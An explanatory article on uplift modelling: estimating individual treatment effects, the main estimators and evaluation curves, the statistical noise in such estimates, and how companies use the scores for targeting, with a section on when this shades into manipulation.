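# Targeting people by estimated treatment effect and the risk of automated manipulation

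## What it means to target people by treatment effect

A treatment effect is the difference between what a person does after an intervention and what the same person would have done without it. Targeting by treatment effect means choosing whom to contact by the estimated size of that difference. A shop, a phone company or an election campaign estimates it for everyone on its list and writes to the people with the largest estimates. The practice developed in direct marketing in the 1990s, and political campaigns and AI systems now use versions of it.

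Suppose a retailer can afford to send 1,000 discount offers. It has 1,000 loyal customers, of whom 500 will buy this month anyway and 510 will buy if they get the offer. It also has 1,000 occasional customers, of whom 50 will buy without the offer and 120 will buy with it. Many retailers would rank these people with a response model, which scores people by how likely they are to buy, whether or not the offer causes it. That model would rank the loyal customers first. Mailing them would appear to produce 510 sales, but the offer would cause only ten, and the retailer would give a discount on 500 purchases that people were going to make at full price. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, call this almost the worst possible outcome from some points of view. An uplift model instead scores people by their estimated treatment effect. It would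 rank the occasional customers first, and mailing them would cause 70 additional sales.

Radcliffe and Surry also describe a real case in which US Bank mailed an offer for a high-value product to its existing customers. Mailing all of them made money. Mailing only the top 30% ranked by a response model produced almost exactly zero extra sales, because the model had selected people who would have bought anyway. Mailing a different 30%, selected by an uplift model, produced 90% of the extra sales from the full mailing. Radcliffe and Surry developed uplift software commercially, so this is probably one of their better results, but targeting people who would have bought anyway is a mistake whatever the size of the gain from uplift modelling.

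### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define an individual treatment effect using two potential outcomes for each person. Y(1) is what a customer does if the offer arrives, and Y(0) is what the same customer does if it doesn't, with 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because a customer either gets the offer or doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes happens. The other is called the counterfactual. Collecting more data about that customer doesn't help. A firm could send the offer in March and withhold it in April, but by April the customer has already had the March offer and may have bought the coat.

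What data can show is an average over similar people. Let X stand for the characteristics the firm has on file, such as age and past purchases. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among people who share the characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

*A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (Zhang, Li and Liu, 2021) notes that the CATE is the best available guess at the individual effect, in the sense of having the smallest expected squared error. A person's actual effect can differ from it.

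Even this average contains outcomes that never happened, and random assignment is the usual way around the difficulty. Let T be 1 for people who got the offer and 0 for those who did not. The firm can compute the purchase rate among people of type x who got the offer, and subtract the rate among people of type x who did not:

E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x]

If sales staff chose the recipients and favoured keen customers, this difference overstates the effect, because the recipients would have bought more anyway. If a coin toss chose them, T carries no information about anyone's potential outcomes. The recipients' average is then what the average would be if everyone of type x got the offer, the average in the holdout group (the people the coin toss left out) is what it would be if none of them did, and the difference is τ(x).

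Without random assignment, the analyst has to assume that, once X is taken into account, who got the offer was unrelated to how people would have behaved with or without it. This assumption is called unconfoundedness, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it cannot be tested with data. Every type of person must also have had some chance of getting the offer and some chance of missing it, or there is nothing to compare. Finally, one person's offer must not affect another person's behaviour. This usually holds for radiotherapy but is less certain in marketing, because people forward emails to their friends even when each customer's offer is assigned at random.

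### The four response types

With two potential outcomes and a yes-or-no action, there are only four ways a person can be.

| Type | Without the offer | With the offer | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | Does not buy | Buys | +1 |
| Sure things | Buys | Buys | 0 |
| Lost causes | Does not buy | Does not buy | 0 |
| Sleeping dogs | Buys | Does not buy | −1 |

Customer retention provides a real example of sleeping dogs. Stochastic Solutions' *Identifying who can be saved and who will be driven away*, a 2007 white paper on mobile telephony, describes operators who phoned customers at risk of leaving and so provoked some of them to leave. At one operator, 9% of the 100,000 customers in the holdout group left, compared with 10% of the million the company tried to keep. The paper offers several explanations: some customers were unhappy but had stayed out of lethargy until the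 call prompted them to act, some resented the call itself, and some learned from it that their contract was about to end.

Firms are therefore advised not to contact the sleeping dogs, which is a sound way to keep customers. But a firm that uses treatment effects to decide whom not to contact also profits by not reminding people of an option they would use if they thought of it.

Nobody can confirm which of the four types a customer is, because a person's type depends on both potential outcomes, only one of which can be observed. The CATE doesn't determine how many persuadables a group contains either. Each persuadable adds one to the sum, each sleeping dog subtracts one and everyone else adds nothing, so τ(x) equals the share of persuadables minus the share of sleeping dogs. A value of 0.1 is consistent with a group of 10% persuadables and no sleeping dogs, but also with a group of 30% persuadables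 and 20% sleeping dogs. In the second group, the campaign has the opposite of its intended effect on a fifth of the people.

### How marketers arrived at it

Radcliffe and Surry say they became interested in uplift modeling around 1996, while consulting and building marketing software at Quadstone. Careful firms already judged a campaign by comparing recipients with a holdout group that didn't get the offer, but they chose the next campaign's recipients with models that ignored the holdout group. These response models estimate the chance that a person with characteristics x buys if given the offer, P(buy | x, offer). An uplift model estimates how much the offer changes that chance, P(buy | x, offer) − P(buy | x, no offer).

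The pair described their approach in 1999 as "differential response modelling". Others reached the same idea independently. Lo, at Fidelity Investments, called it "true lift" in 2002, and Hansotia and Rukstales wrote about "incremental value". Quadstone long kept the details of its algorithm a commercial secret, according to REF's *Uplift modelling for improved customer targeting*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research. Radcliffe announced the publication of those details on the blog Scientific Marketer (2011), after about twelve years of building such models for clients.

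Medical statisticians and social scientists had meanwhile been studying what they called heterogeneous treatment effects. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that sorted breast cancer patients into four groups by gene expression. Radiotherapy lengthened survival in two groups, made little difference in a third and shortened survival in the fourth, whose patients correspond to the marketers' "sleeping dogs". The marketers and these researchers hardly read each other's work. Marketers had randomized data and seldom stated their assumptions. The statisticians and social scientists could also use non-experimental data because they made their assumptions explicit. Zhang and colleagues show that, under the three conditions above, both groups were estimating the same quantity, τ(x).

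Marketers can overstate the contrast between response models and uplift models. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) point out in *The Amenability Framework* that an advertisement may change the behaviour of only 200 or 300 people in 100,000, which makes differences in effect very hard to estimate. Where few people would buy without the advertisement, interest in the product may predict both who buys and whom the advertisement influences. A plain response model can then rank people by effect better than a noisy uplift model does. In either case, the aim is to find the people whose behaviour the message will change.

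### Persuasion, manipulation and vulnerability

A treatment effect is the difference a message makes to behaviour, regardless of how the message produces it. Philosophers who write about manipulation focus almost entirely on how the influence works.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion as changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can reflect on and evaluate. This includes open incentives as well as arguments, so an honest discount is persuasion even when it turns a firm refusal into a sale. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in much the same way for chatbots, and says that people often confuse the two.

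There is much less agreement about what manipulation is. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In their view, manipulative practices typically also exploit some vulnerability and target particular people, but only the hiddenness is essential, and close targeting makes a bad practice worse. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of certain ideals: their beliefs should be true, their attention should go to what matters for the choice, and their emotions should fit the situation.

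The two tests disagree about a case in which your friends, who know that you love martinis and should not drink, keep putting martinis in front of you until you give in. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because you could see what your friends were doing and weigh it, and you gave in for bad reasons of your own. Suppose instead that other friends quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know you will see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though you made a better choice. They apply the same reasoning to Uber, which told drivers who tried to log off that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings figure. The messages exploited a known human weakness for reaching goals, but did so openly, so on their view this was not manipulation. It plausibly was on Noggle's test, because the messages drew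 attention to a number that does not matter.

Much familiar manipulation happens in plain view, which is a problem for definitions that require secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are all hard to miss. Susser and colleagues reply that people who see the pressure and yield to it have acted on bad reasons, or have been coerced if they could not resist. Excluding these cases seems a lot to give up for a tidy definition. Nagging is also a problem for Noggle's view, since it need not instil any faulty belief or emotion. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery view, of which Noggle's is the leading version, the most influential account, but argues that it fails. In 2025 Noggle widened his test to say that manipulation works by inducing a mistake,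 and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is one kind of mistake.

A working definition of manipulation doesn't require settling which account of it is correct. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting its weaknesses, rather than by giving reasons the person could weigh. Secrecy often helps, but manipulation can work without it.

Whether manipulation requires intent is a harder question, and it bears directly on automated targeting. Susser and colleagues hold that someone must intend the influence to be hidden. But an algorithm can try many messages, keep whichever ones raise sales, and end up with one that would plainly be manipulative if a person had chosen it. One could conclude that this isn't manipulation because nobody meant it, or one could drop the requirement of intent. Klenk gives a third answer, which the Stanford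 Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. On this view, to manipulate people is to influence them while disregarding whether the method shows them any reason to do what one wants. A firm that ranks customers by treatment effect and considers nothing else nearly fits that description, whatever its intentions. The philosopher Claudia Mills made a similar point in 1995, before uplift models were in use, when she wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

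Susceptibility, meaning how readily manipulative influence moves a person, is different from need, and neither is the same as a large treatment effect. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes biases that nearly everyone shares, such as sensitivity to how a choice is framed, from vulnerabilities specific to one person, such as particular fears or an empty bank account. Its example is a bank that aims advertisements for high-interest loans at the financially desperate. If the terms are clear and the borrower takes the loan because the rent is due, the bank has exploited a need, perhaps wrongly, but it has given a reason that the borrower could weigh. If the advertisement hides the interest rate, or the bank times it for a moment of panic so that the borrower will not read that far, the bank has also manipulated the borrower. Someone who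 has wanted a coat all winter and buys it on hearing of a price cut has as large a treatment effect as anyone can have, but no one has exploited any weakness in her judgement.

An uplift model cannot distinguish her from a man who buys the same coat because a message made him afraid of missing out. Fernández-Loría and Loría treat the CATE as a signal of "amenability", a person's latent proclivity to be influenced, whatever its cause. They cite an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which a fashion retailer told customers not to "lose" their discount. The estimated effects correlated with loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain, although the retailer had never observed this trait and could only infer it from customers' behaviour. So at least some of the difference in how customers responded was related to a bias that the wording was designed to appeal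 to. Another retailer might get the same scores from an advertisement that simply stated the price. The formula for τ(x) includes what people did, whether they got the message and what the firm knew about them beforehand, but not why the message worked, so a high score could mean that the offer suited the person or that they were easily led.

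## How the effect on each person is estimated

A firm that wants to score its customers by treatment effect normally begins with a randomized experiment. Suppose an invented retailer sorts its customers by how often they bought last year, tosses a coin to decide whether each one gets an offer, and finds these purchase rates:

| Type of customer | Bought without the offer | Bought with the offer | Estimated effect | Rank in a response model | Rank in an uplift model |
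|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 60% | 62% | 2 points | 1 | 2 |
| Occasional | 15% | 25% | 10 points | 2 | 1 |
| Rare | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 3 | 3 |

As with the loyal customers in the earlier example, the response model puts the regulars first although the offer changes little for them.

With only three types of customer, the retailer can estimate the effect on each type by subtraction. A real customer file may hold hundreds of characteristics, and hardly any two customers match on all of them, so the analyst has to fit a model that pools similar people. The analyst can't fit it the usual way, by comparing its output with known answers, because nobody observes an individual effect. Statisticians have found several ways around this.

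### The main estimators

As before, T is whether a customer got the offer, Y is whether the customer bought, and X is what the firm knows about the customer. The purchase rate among people of type x is μ₁(x) for those who got the offer and μ₀(x) for those who did not. The chance that a person of type x got the offer is e(x). A hat marks an estimate.

The simplest method fits one purchase model to the recipients and another to the holdout group, then subtracts:

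τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) calls this the T-learner, with T for "two". Its weakness is that the difference between the two models can be a poor estimate of the effect even when each model predicts purchases well. The paper's example has ten recipients and a large holdout group. A careful analyst fits a straight line to the ten recipients, but the holdout group is big enough to support a line with jumps in it. Subtracting one line from the other produces an estimated effect that jumps too, although the true effect is the same for everyone. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) describes the same fault in regressions that shrink their coefficients toward zero to avoid overfitting. Each model's coefficients shrink separately, so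 the difference between the models can move away from zero even when the offer affects nobody.

Fitting a single model that includes the offer as an input avoids this problem. But if the offer predicts purchases only weakly, the model may leave it out, and Künzel and colleagues found that this can bias the scores toward zero.

The transformed-outcome method replaces each customer's purchase record with a number that averages out to the treatment effect:

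Z = Y · (T − e(X)) / [e(X)(1 − e(X))]

When a coin toss decides who gets the offer, Z is 2 for a customer who got it and bought, −2 for one who bought without it, and 0 for anyone who did not buy. Among 200 occasional buyers, half of them recipients, the retailer would record 25 values of 2 and 15 of −2. These sum to 20, and dividing by 200 gives 0.10, the correct effect. The analyst can therefore estimate the effect directly by fitting any ordinary regression method to Z. But Z is noisy, so an effect of 0.10 is hard to detect among values of −2, 0 and 2. The method did poorly in simulations by Künzel and colleagues, though they say it may do well in other settings.

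Their own proposal, the X-learner, is for experiments in which one group is much larger than the other. It starts with the two purchase models and uses them to fill in the outcome that each customer did not have. A recipient's imputed effect is Y − μ̂₀(X), what the customer did minus what the holdout model predicts. For a customer in the holdout group it is μ̂₁(X) − Y. The analyst fits one effect model to each set, τ̂₁ to the recipients and τ̂₀ to the holdouts, and takes a weighted average:

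τ̂(x) = ê(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − ê(x)) τ̂₁(x)

If only a few customers got the offer, ê(x) is small, so most of the weight falls on τ̂₁, which relies on the purchase model that was fitted with plenty of data.

The R-learner of Nie and Wager deals with customers who had different chances of getting the offer. It first predicts each customer's purchase from X alone, m̂(X), and each customer's chance of the offer, ê(X). It then looks for the effect function that best explains what is left over, by minimizing

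Σ [ (Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) − (Tᵢ − ê(Xᵢ)) τ(Xᵢ) ]²

*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) restates this as a weighted regression with weights (T − ê(X))², so a customer who was almost certain to get the offer, and did, gets very little weight. Nie and Wager illustrate the danger of ignoring differences in the chance of treatment, using records of 1.9 million people from an experiment on get-out-the-vote phone calls in which some people were more likely to be called than others. A naive comparison puts the effect of a call on turnout at 4%. After correction for the unequal chances, any effect is smaller than 1% in either direction.

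The doubly robust learner, or DR-learner, combines the two purchase models with the transformed outcome. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, computes for each customer

φ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + (T − ê(X)) / [ê(X)(1 − ê(X))] · (Y − μ̂_T(X))

and regresses φ on X. The last term corrects the purchase models by their own errors. Because it magnifies only those errors, and not the whole purchase record, φ is much less noisy than Z. The bias that remains depends on the error in ê multiplied by the error in the purchase models, so it is small if either is accurate, and in a proper experiment the firm knows e(x) exactly. Kennedy simulated a treatment that did nothing in a population whose outcomes followed a jagged curve. The two-model method turned the jaggedness into spurious effects. The transformed outcome largely avoided that, and over 500 repetitions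 the doubly robust version cut its variance by a factor of nearly twenty.

Causal forests take a different route, which Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, set out. A causal tree divides the customers by one characteristic after another, for instance at age 40 and then by last year's spending, choosing divisions that make the estimated effects differ as much as possible. In each final group, or leaf, the estimate is a plain subtraction, and the forest averages the estimates of many trees, B of them, each grown on a random part of the data:

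τ̂(x) = (1/B) Σ_b [ mean of Y among recipients in x's leaf of tree b − mean of Y among holdouts in that leaf ]

The analyst no longer has to choose the groups in advance, and Wager and Athey proved that the estimates come with valid confidence intervals in large samples. Their proof requires "honesty", meaning that one part of the data is used to form the groups and another to measure the effects, so a fluke that creates a group cannot also inflate that group's estimated effect. This split leaves less data for each step. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) notes that honesty needs large samples, and that Dandl and colleagues got better results without it in simulations of a randomized trial. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) examines when honesty helps and when it hurts.

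No estimator is best in every case, and with enough data the choice may hardly matter. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which about 38,000 Michigan voters got a letter about their turnout and 191,000 did not. The data included only seven characteristics of each voter. The single-model and two-model scores had a correlation of 0.99. In smaller samples simulated from the same data, the two-model method did worse and the X-learner did best.

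### Checking a ranking

Since nobody can compare a score with a customer's true effect, analysts check the ranking instead. They take customers from the experiment whose data played no part in fitting the model, sort them by score and look at the top k. Because a coin toss decided who got the offer, that group contains both recipients and holdouts. Let n₁ and n₀ be their numbers and r₁ and r₀ the purchases they made. The estimated number of extra sales from contacting the top k is

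G(k) = k · (r₁/n₁ − r₀/n₀)

Verhelst, Petit and colleagues (2023), in *Uplift vs. predictive modeling*, use this formula, with the sign reversed because they study customers who leave. Plotting G for every possible k gives an uplift curve, and the closely related Qini curve also shows how the total gain grows as the firm contacts more people. If the invented retailer has 10,000 customers of each type, the extra sales would be as follows:

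| Share of the list contacted | Response model | Uplift model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 200 | 1,000 | 433 |
| Two thirds | 1,200 | 1,200 | 867 |
| Everyone | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

The two models' results differ greatly if the retailer can afford 10,000 offers, but are the same if it can afford 20,000. A model's performance is commonly summarized by the area between its curve and the straight line for random choice, which is used as a Qini coefficient. The uplift ranking here yields an average of 300 more sales than random choice across all possible shares of the list, while the response ranking yields 33 more.

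Such an average depends on how much weight each share gets. In 2021 Yadlowsky and colleagues proposed a general family of measures, called rank-weighted average treatment effects or RATE, which makes the weights explicit. For each share q, the analyst computes how far the average effect in the top q exceeds the average effect in the whole population, and then adds up these differences with weights w(q):

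RATE = ∫₀¹ w(q) · [average effect in the top q − average effect overall] dq

Setting w(q) = q gives the Qini area per customer, which is 1.0 percentage point for the retailer's uplift ranking and 0.1 for its response ranking. Setting w(q) = 1 gives small campaigns more influence, and the values become 3.2 points for the uplift ranking and −0.5 for the response ranking. The response model is therefore slightly better than chance on the first measure and worse than chance on the second, because a small campaign using it would contact only the regulars. A firm that knows how many people it will contact should check that point on the curve before any summary measure.

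### How noisy the scores are

The retailer's table gives each rate as if it were exact, but measuring effects precisely takes very large experiments. Suppose 10% of customers buy without the offer and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of one percentage point, using the usual 5% significance level. It needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.10 · 0.90 / 0.01² ≈ 14,100

people in each arm, meaning 14,100 recipients and as many holdouts.

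Now suppose the firm wants to know whether the effect differs between the younger and older halves of its customers, and the true difference is half a point. Each half has only half the people, which doubles the variance of its estimated effect, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The difference is also half as large as the average effect, so detecting it would take four times as many people even if the variance were the same. Altogether the firm needs 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people, or about 226,000 in each arm. That is enough for only one comparison between two groups chosen in advance, whereas an uplift model is meant to distinguish far smaller groups that it must also identify from the data.

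Noise also makes the highest scores too high. Imagine 100 groups of customers, each with 1,800 recipients and 1,800 holdouts, and suppose the offer raises purchases by exactly one point in every group. At a 10% purchase rate, each estimate has a standard error of about one point. If the firm picks the ten groups with the highest estimates, those estimates will average about 2.75 points, although the true effect is still one point. The ten lowest will average about −0.75, so the firm may believe it has found sleeping dogs when it has none. This would happen even though the experiment includes 360,000 people and each estimate is unbiased. Selecting groups by their estimates causes the problem, because the groups at the top are disproportionately those with positive errors.

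Real differences between groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the true effects have variance V and the estimates add noise with variance S, both roughly bell-shaped. A group that scores d points above the average is then really about d · V/(V + S) points above it. If the standard deviation is half a point for the true effects and one point for the noise, that fraction is one fifth, so a group that appears to be three points above the average is typically only 0.6 points above it. *The Impact of Heteroskedasticity on Uplift Modeling* (Bokelmann and Lessmann, 2023) cites Huang and Ascarza as finding this pattern in uplift models, which overestimated effects at the top of the ranking and underestimated them at the bottom. Analysts can avoid this bias by choosing the top group with one part of the data and measuring its effect with another.

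The noise also varies from person to person. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the retailer's regular buyers without the offer and 0.02 for its rare buyers. Bokelmann and Lessmann simulated 10,000 experiments with a treatment that had no effect on anyone and purchase probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The single-model method, the two-model method and a causal forest were all right on average, but they tended to rank people with probabilities near one half at the very top or the very bottom. If those people also have the largest true effects, many of the best targets will be ranked at the bottom.

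### When a response model does as well or better

That appears to have happened in the advertising company Criteo's public dataset of nearly 14 million records from a randomized experiment. Fernández-Loría and Provost reported in 2022 that a model that only predicted the outcome ranked people by effect better than a two-model uplift estimate did. Bokelmann and Lessmann repeated the comparison, fitting both models on 10% of the records and evaluating them on 80%, and got the same result. Their uplift curve rose steeply at the end because the 5% of people with the lowest scores had unusually large effects. A firm using this model would have done better to contact both the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked people.

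An earlier paper by Fernández-Loría and Provost, *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021), gives a more general reason why an apparently wrong model can choose well. A targeting decision depends only on which side of a cut-off a person falls. If the invented retailer's offer pays for itself when it raises purchases by more than five percentage points, the response model leads to the right decision for both occasional and rare buyers, even though its figure for occasional buyers is 25% when the effect is ten points, and its figure for rare buyers is 3% when the effect is one point. A far more accurate estimate leads to the wrong decision if it falls just on the wrong side of five points. In theory, estimating effects and deciding whom to target converge with unlimited data, but the paper reports that a gap can persist with more than half a billion observations.

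The response model still fails on the regulars, whom it scores at 62%. Fernández-Loría and Loría show that this kind of failure does not arise if a person's characteristics affect the score only through how easily the intervention influences that person, and if the score rises steadily with that ease. The retailer's scores rise with the offer's effect among rare and occasional buyers, but not once regulars are included, so the response model is a safer guide for products that few people buy unprompted. A firm can therefore end up targeting the people who are easiest to influence without running an experiment or estimating an effect.

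How often this happens depends largely on noise. Using mathematical analysis and simulations, Verhelst and colleagues found that the response model performs better in most cases once the variance of the uplift estimates exceeds a threshold. The result also depends on how informative the customer data are about the outcome and on the costs of the campaign.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) compares several rules for targeting reminders to renew student aid. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and the organization ideas42 ran experiments with more than 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. Everyone got the college's usual emails. Randomly chosen students also got emails and texts designed to trigger loss aversion, planning and commitment. In 2017 half of 25,167 students got these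 messages, which raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. In 2018 the messages raised it from 38% to 50%. The researchers found no sign that the messages discouraged anyone.

They then estimated what the college would have gained in 2017 if it could have sent the messages to only half the students:

| How the college chooses the half | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
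| Students least likely to apply unprompted | Less than a third |
| At random | 50% |
| Largest effects according to a causal forest | About 68% (95% interval 60–77%) |
| Largest effects according to a simple formula built on a response model | About 75% (95% interval 67–84%) |

Prioritizing the students least likely to apply, a natural way to try to help those most at risk, did much worse than choosing at random. The messages were a weak push that worked best on people already close to applying. Prioritizing the students most likely to apply even beat the causal forest when the college could reach a large share of students.

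The rule that did best starts from f(x), a machine-learning prediction of whether a student would apply without the messages. It takes the experiment's help only to fit a short formula, in which the messages shift everyone by the same amount β on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of applying = a + b · log-odds of f(x) + β · T

A constant shift on this scale changes the probability most when it starts near 50%. If β were 0.4, for example, a student's chance of applying would rise from 50% to about 60%, but only from 5% to about 7% or from 95% to about 97%. Targeting by this formula therefore prioritizes undecided people. The formula could be badly wrong where effects follow another pattern, but it requires estimating very little, which helps when data are scarce.

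Data were scarce here, even with 25,167 students. The estimated average effect in 2017 had a standard error of 0.6 points. By the arithmetic above, the standard error for a difference between two halves of the sample is twice as large, so the difference would have to be about 3.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Athey and colleagues put the actual difference between students with above-median and below-median scores at around three to five points. They also measured how much the causal forest's scores exaggerated differences in effect, using a calibration slope that would be 1 if differences in score matched differences in effect and 0 if the scores were pure noise. The slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, so the scores reflected real differences but exaggerated them. In simulations based on the same data, the causal forest did best when the researchers tripled the variation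 in effects, and comparatively worse when they halved the number of students and the variation was weak.

### Robustness to imperfect data

All of these comparisons used randomized data, which many firms do not have. Yang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, tested nine estimators on data with known faults. They took the characteristics of 64,000 customers from a public marketing dataset and simulated the offers and purchases, so they knew the true effect on each customer. They varied four faults: offers that went to some kinds of customer more than others, customers who influenced each other, errors in the recorded characteristics, and missing characteristics.

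How accurately a method predicted individual effects often did not match how well it targeted customers. The clearest example is the RA-learner, a relative of the X-learner that fits a single model to all the imputed effects. When the assignment of offers was most skewed, it had the smallest prediction error of the nine methods, 1.73 against 2.39 to 2.95 for the others. But the gain from contacting the 30% of customers it ranked highest was also the smallest, at 1.58 against 2.63 to 2.71. TARNet, a neural network that learns a shared description of customers and then separately predicts their outcomes with and without the offer, did reasonably well at both prediction and targeting.

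Yang and colleagues also tested whether the usual measures identify the best model when the data are faulty. With mildly skewed offers and 30% of customers contacted, a measure based on the difference in average outcomes ranked the nine models almost as their true gains did, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.35 for the Qini coefficient. Their version of the Qini coefficient multiplies the holdout group's purchases by the ratio of recipients to holdouts, so a few chance purchases in a small holdout group can distort the result. With the most skewed offers, the correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.23 respectively. However, the Qini coefficient did better than the alternatives under skewed offers when the firm contacted only 10% of its customers. These results come from one set of customers with invented behaviour, and other data could favour other models.

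Skewed offers are the problem a firm is most likely to create for itself. Once it contacts only the customers its model ranks highest, it stops collecting data on what those customers would do without the offer and what the rest would do with it. It can learn these things from new data only if it keeps assigning some offers at random.

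## How companies turn effect estimates into targeting

A company that has scored its customers still has to decide whom to contact. The simplest targeting rule is to contact a person if the estimated effect, multiplied by the value of a sale, exceeds the cost of the contact:

τ̂(x) · v > c

Suppose the invented retailer earns $20 on each sale and pays 10 cents to send each offer. Raising a customer's chance of buying by one percentage point is worth 20 cents, so even the rare buyers are worth contacting. But if the offer is a $4 discount, the retailer also gives up $4 on every recipient who buys, including those who would have paid full price. Zhao and Harinen (2019), in *Uplift Modeling for Multiple Treatments with Cost Optimization*, describe how Uber deals with this. They separate the cost of sending, c, from the cost that a purchase triggers, s, and the rule becomes

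(v − s) · μ̂₁(x) − v · μ̂₀(x) > c

For the retailer, the discount changes the answer for two of the three types of customer:

| Type of customer | Gain per offer if only sending costs money | Gain per offer with a $4 discount |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | $0.30 | −$2.18 |
| Occasional | $1.90 | $0.90 |
| Rare | $0.10 | −$0.02 |

The regulars are now the worst people to contact, because most of them would have paid full price.

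Every term in this rule is a gain or loss to the company. A customer's annoyance or regret counts only if it costs the company money. Uber included one such cost. People who get too many emails unsubscribe, so Zhao and Harinen added an allowance for this to the cost of sending.

Zhao and Harinen tested the rule on an experiment in which Uber promoted a new product. Of the users who got no message, 0.53% started using the product, compared with 1.39% of those who got the first promotion and 2.18% of those who got the second. To protect business information, Zhao and Harinen rescaled the costs, setting the value of a new user at 1, the cost of sending at 0.01, and the costs of the two promotions at 0.2 and 0.3. By the formula above, the average gain per person was 0.0053 with no message, 0.0011 with the first promotion and 0.0053 with the second. The second promotion therefore quadrupled the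 share of people who started using the product but gained Uber no more than sending no message. Models that chose the best option for each person after costs did significantly better than any single option for everyone, while uplift models that ignored costs did not.

### Spending a limited budget

A company with a fixed budget ranks its customers by estimated effect and targets them in order until the money runs out. If some customers cost more than others, it should rank them by effect per dollar. *Free Lunch! Retrospective Uplift Modeling for Dynamic Promotions Recommendation within ROI Constraints* (Goldenberg, Albert and colleagues, 2020) describes such a rule at the travel site Booking.com. The company wanted as many extra bookings as possible from a promotion that at least broke even, so it ranked visitors by the extra bookings an offer would cause, divided by the extra loss. The surplus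 from profitable offers could pay for offers that lost money but still caused bookings.

Ranking by effect alone did much worse than ranking by effect per dollar. On recorded data, a transformed-outcome model had the largest area under the uplift curve (0.912), but Booking.com could have used it to make the offer to only 2.4% of visitors before losing money. That would have gained 38.6% of the extra bookings the company would get by making the offer to everyone. A model built around effect per dollar had a smaller area (about 0.81), but with it the company could have made the offer to 31.4% of visitors and gained 79.7% of the extra bookings.

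The rule also has to work when there are several possible promotions. Suppose a small discount raises someone's chance of booking by two points at an expected loss of $1, and a larger one raises it by three points at a loss of $3. If the company's cut-off is one point per dollar, this person should get the small discount, because the larger one adds only half a point for each extra dollar. *E-Commerce Promotions Personalization via Online Multiple-Choice Knapsack with Uplift Modeling* (Albert and Goldenberg, 2021) shows how Booking.com can apply this reasoning as each visitor arrives. The company can't know who will visit next, so it keeps adjusting the cut-off according to the visitors it has seen and the budget it has left. The method achieved more than 99.7% of the best possible result on several datasets.

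### The cycle of experiments and retraining

Booking.com's free-benefit promotion shows how a company gets from an experiment to a campaign. It first ran a randomized experiment for several weeks, in which everyone in one group got the offer and nobody in the other did. The offer increased bookings but lost money. Booking.com then trained its models on the records, which covered more than 100 million visits, and chose a cut-off. Finally it ran a second experiment with four randomly chosen groups:

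| Who got the offer | Share of visitors | Extra bookings, compared with making the offer to everyone | Return on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | – |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | Below zero |
| Visitors above a fixed cut-off | About 31% planned | 66% | 0.36 |
| Visitors above an adjusted cut-off | 47% | 74% on average, 80% in the last period | 0.24 |

The fixed cut-off turned out to be stricter than necessary because the promotion only had to break even. For the last group, Booking.com periodically re-estimated how the return depended on the share of visitors who got the offer and used the results to lower the cut-off.

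Besides serving as a comparison, the first two groups provided new randomized data about visitors on both sides of the cut-off, which a company needs to retrain its model without relying on skewed data. Collecting this data means losing bookings in one group and wasting offers in the other.

In 2019, Uber was building a platform to make such cycles routine. Staff would choose an outcome, a past experiment, the costs and a cut-off, such as the top-scoring half of users. The platform would train several uplift models and keep the one that performed best. It would then score the users eligible for the next campaign and pass the scores to the systems that send emails, texts and notifications.

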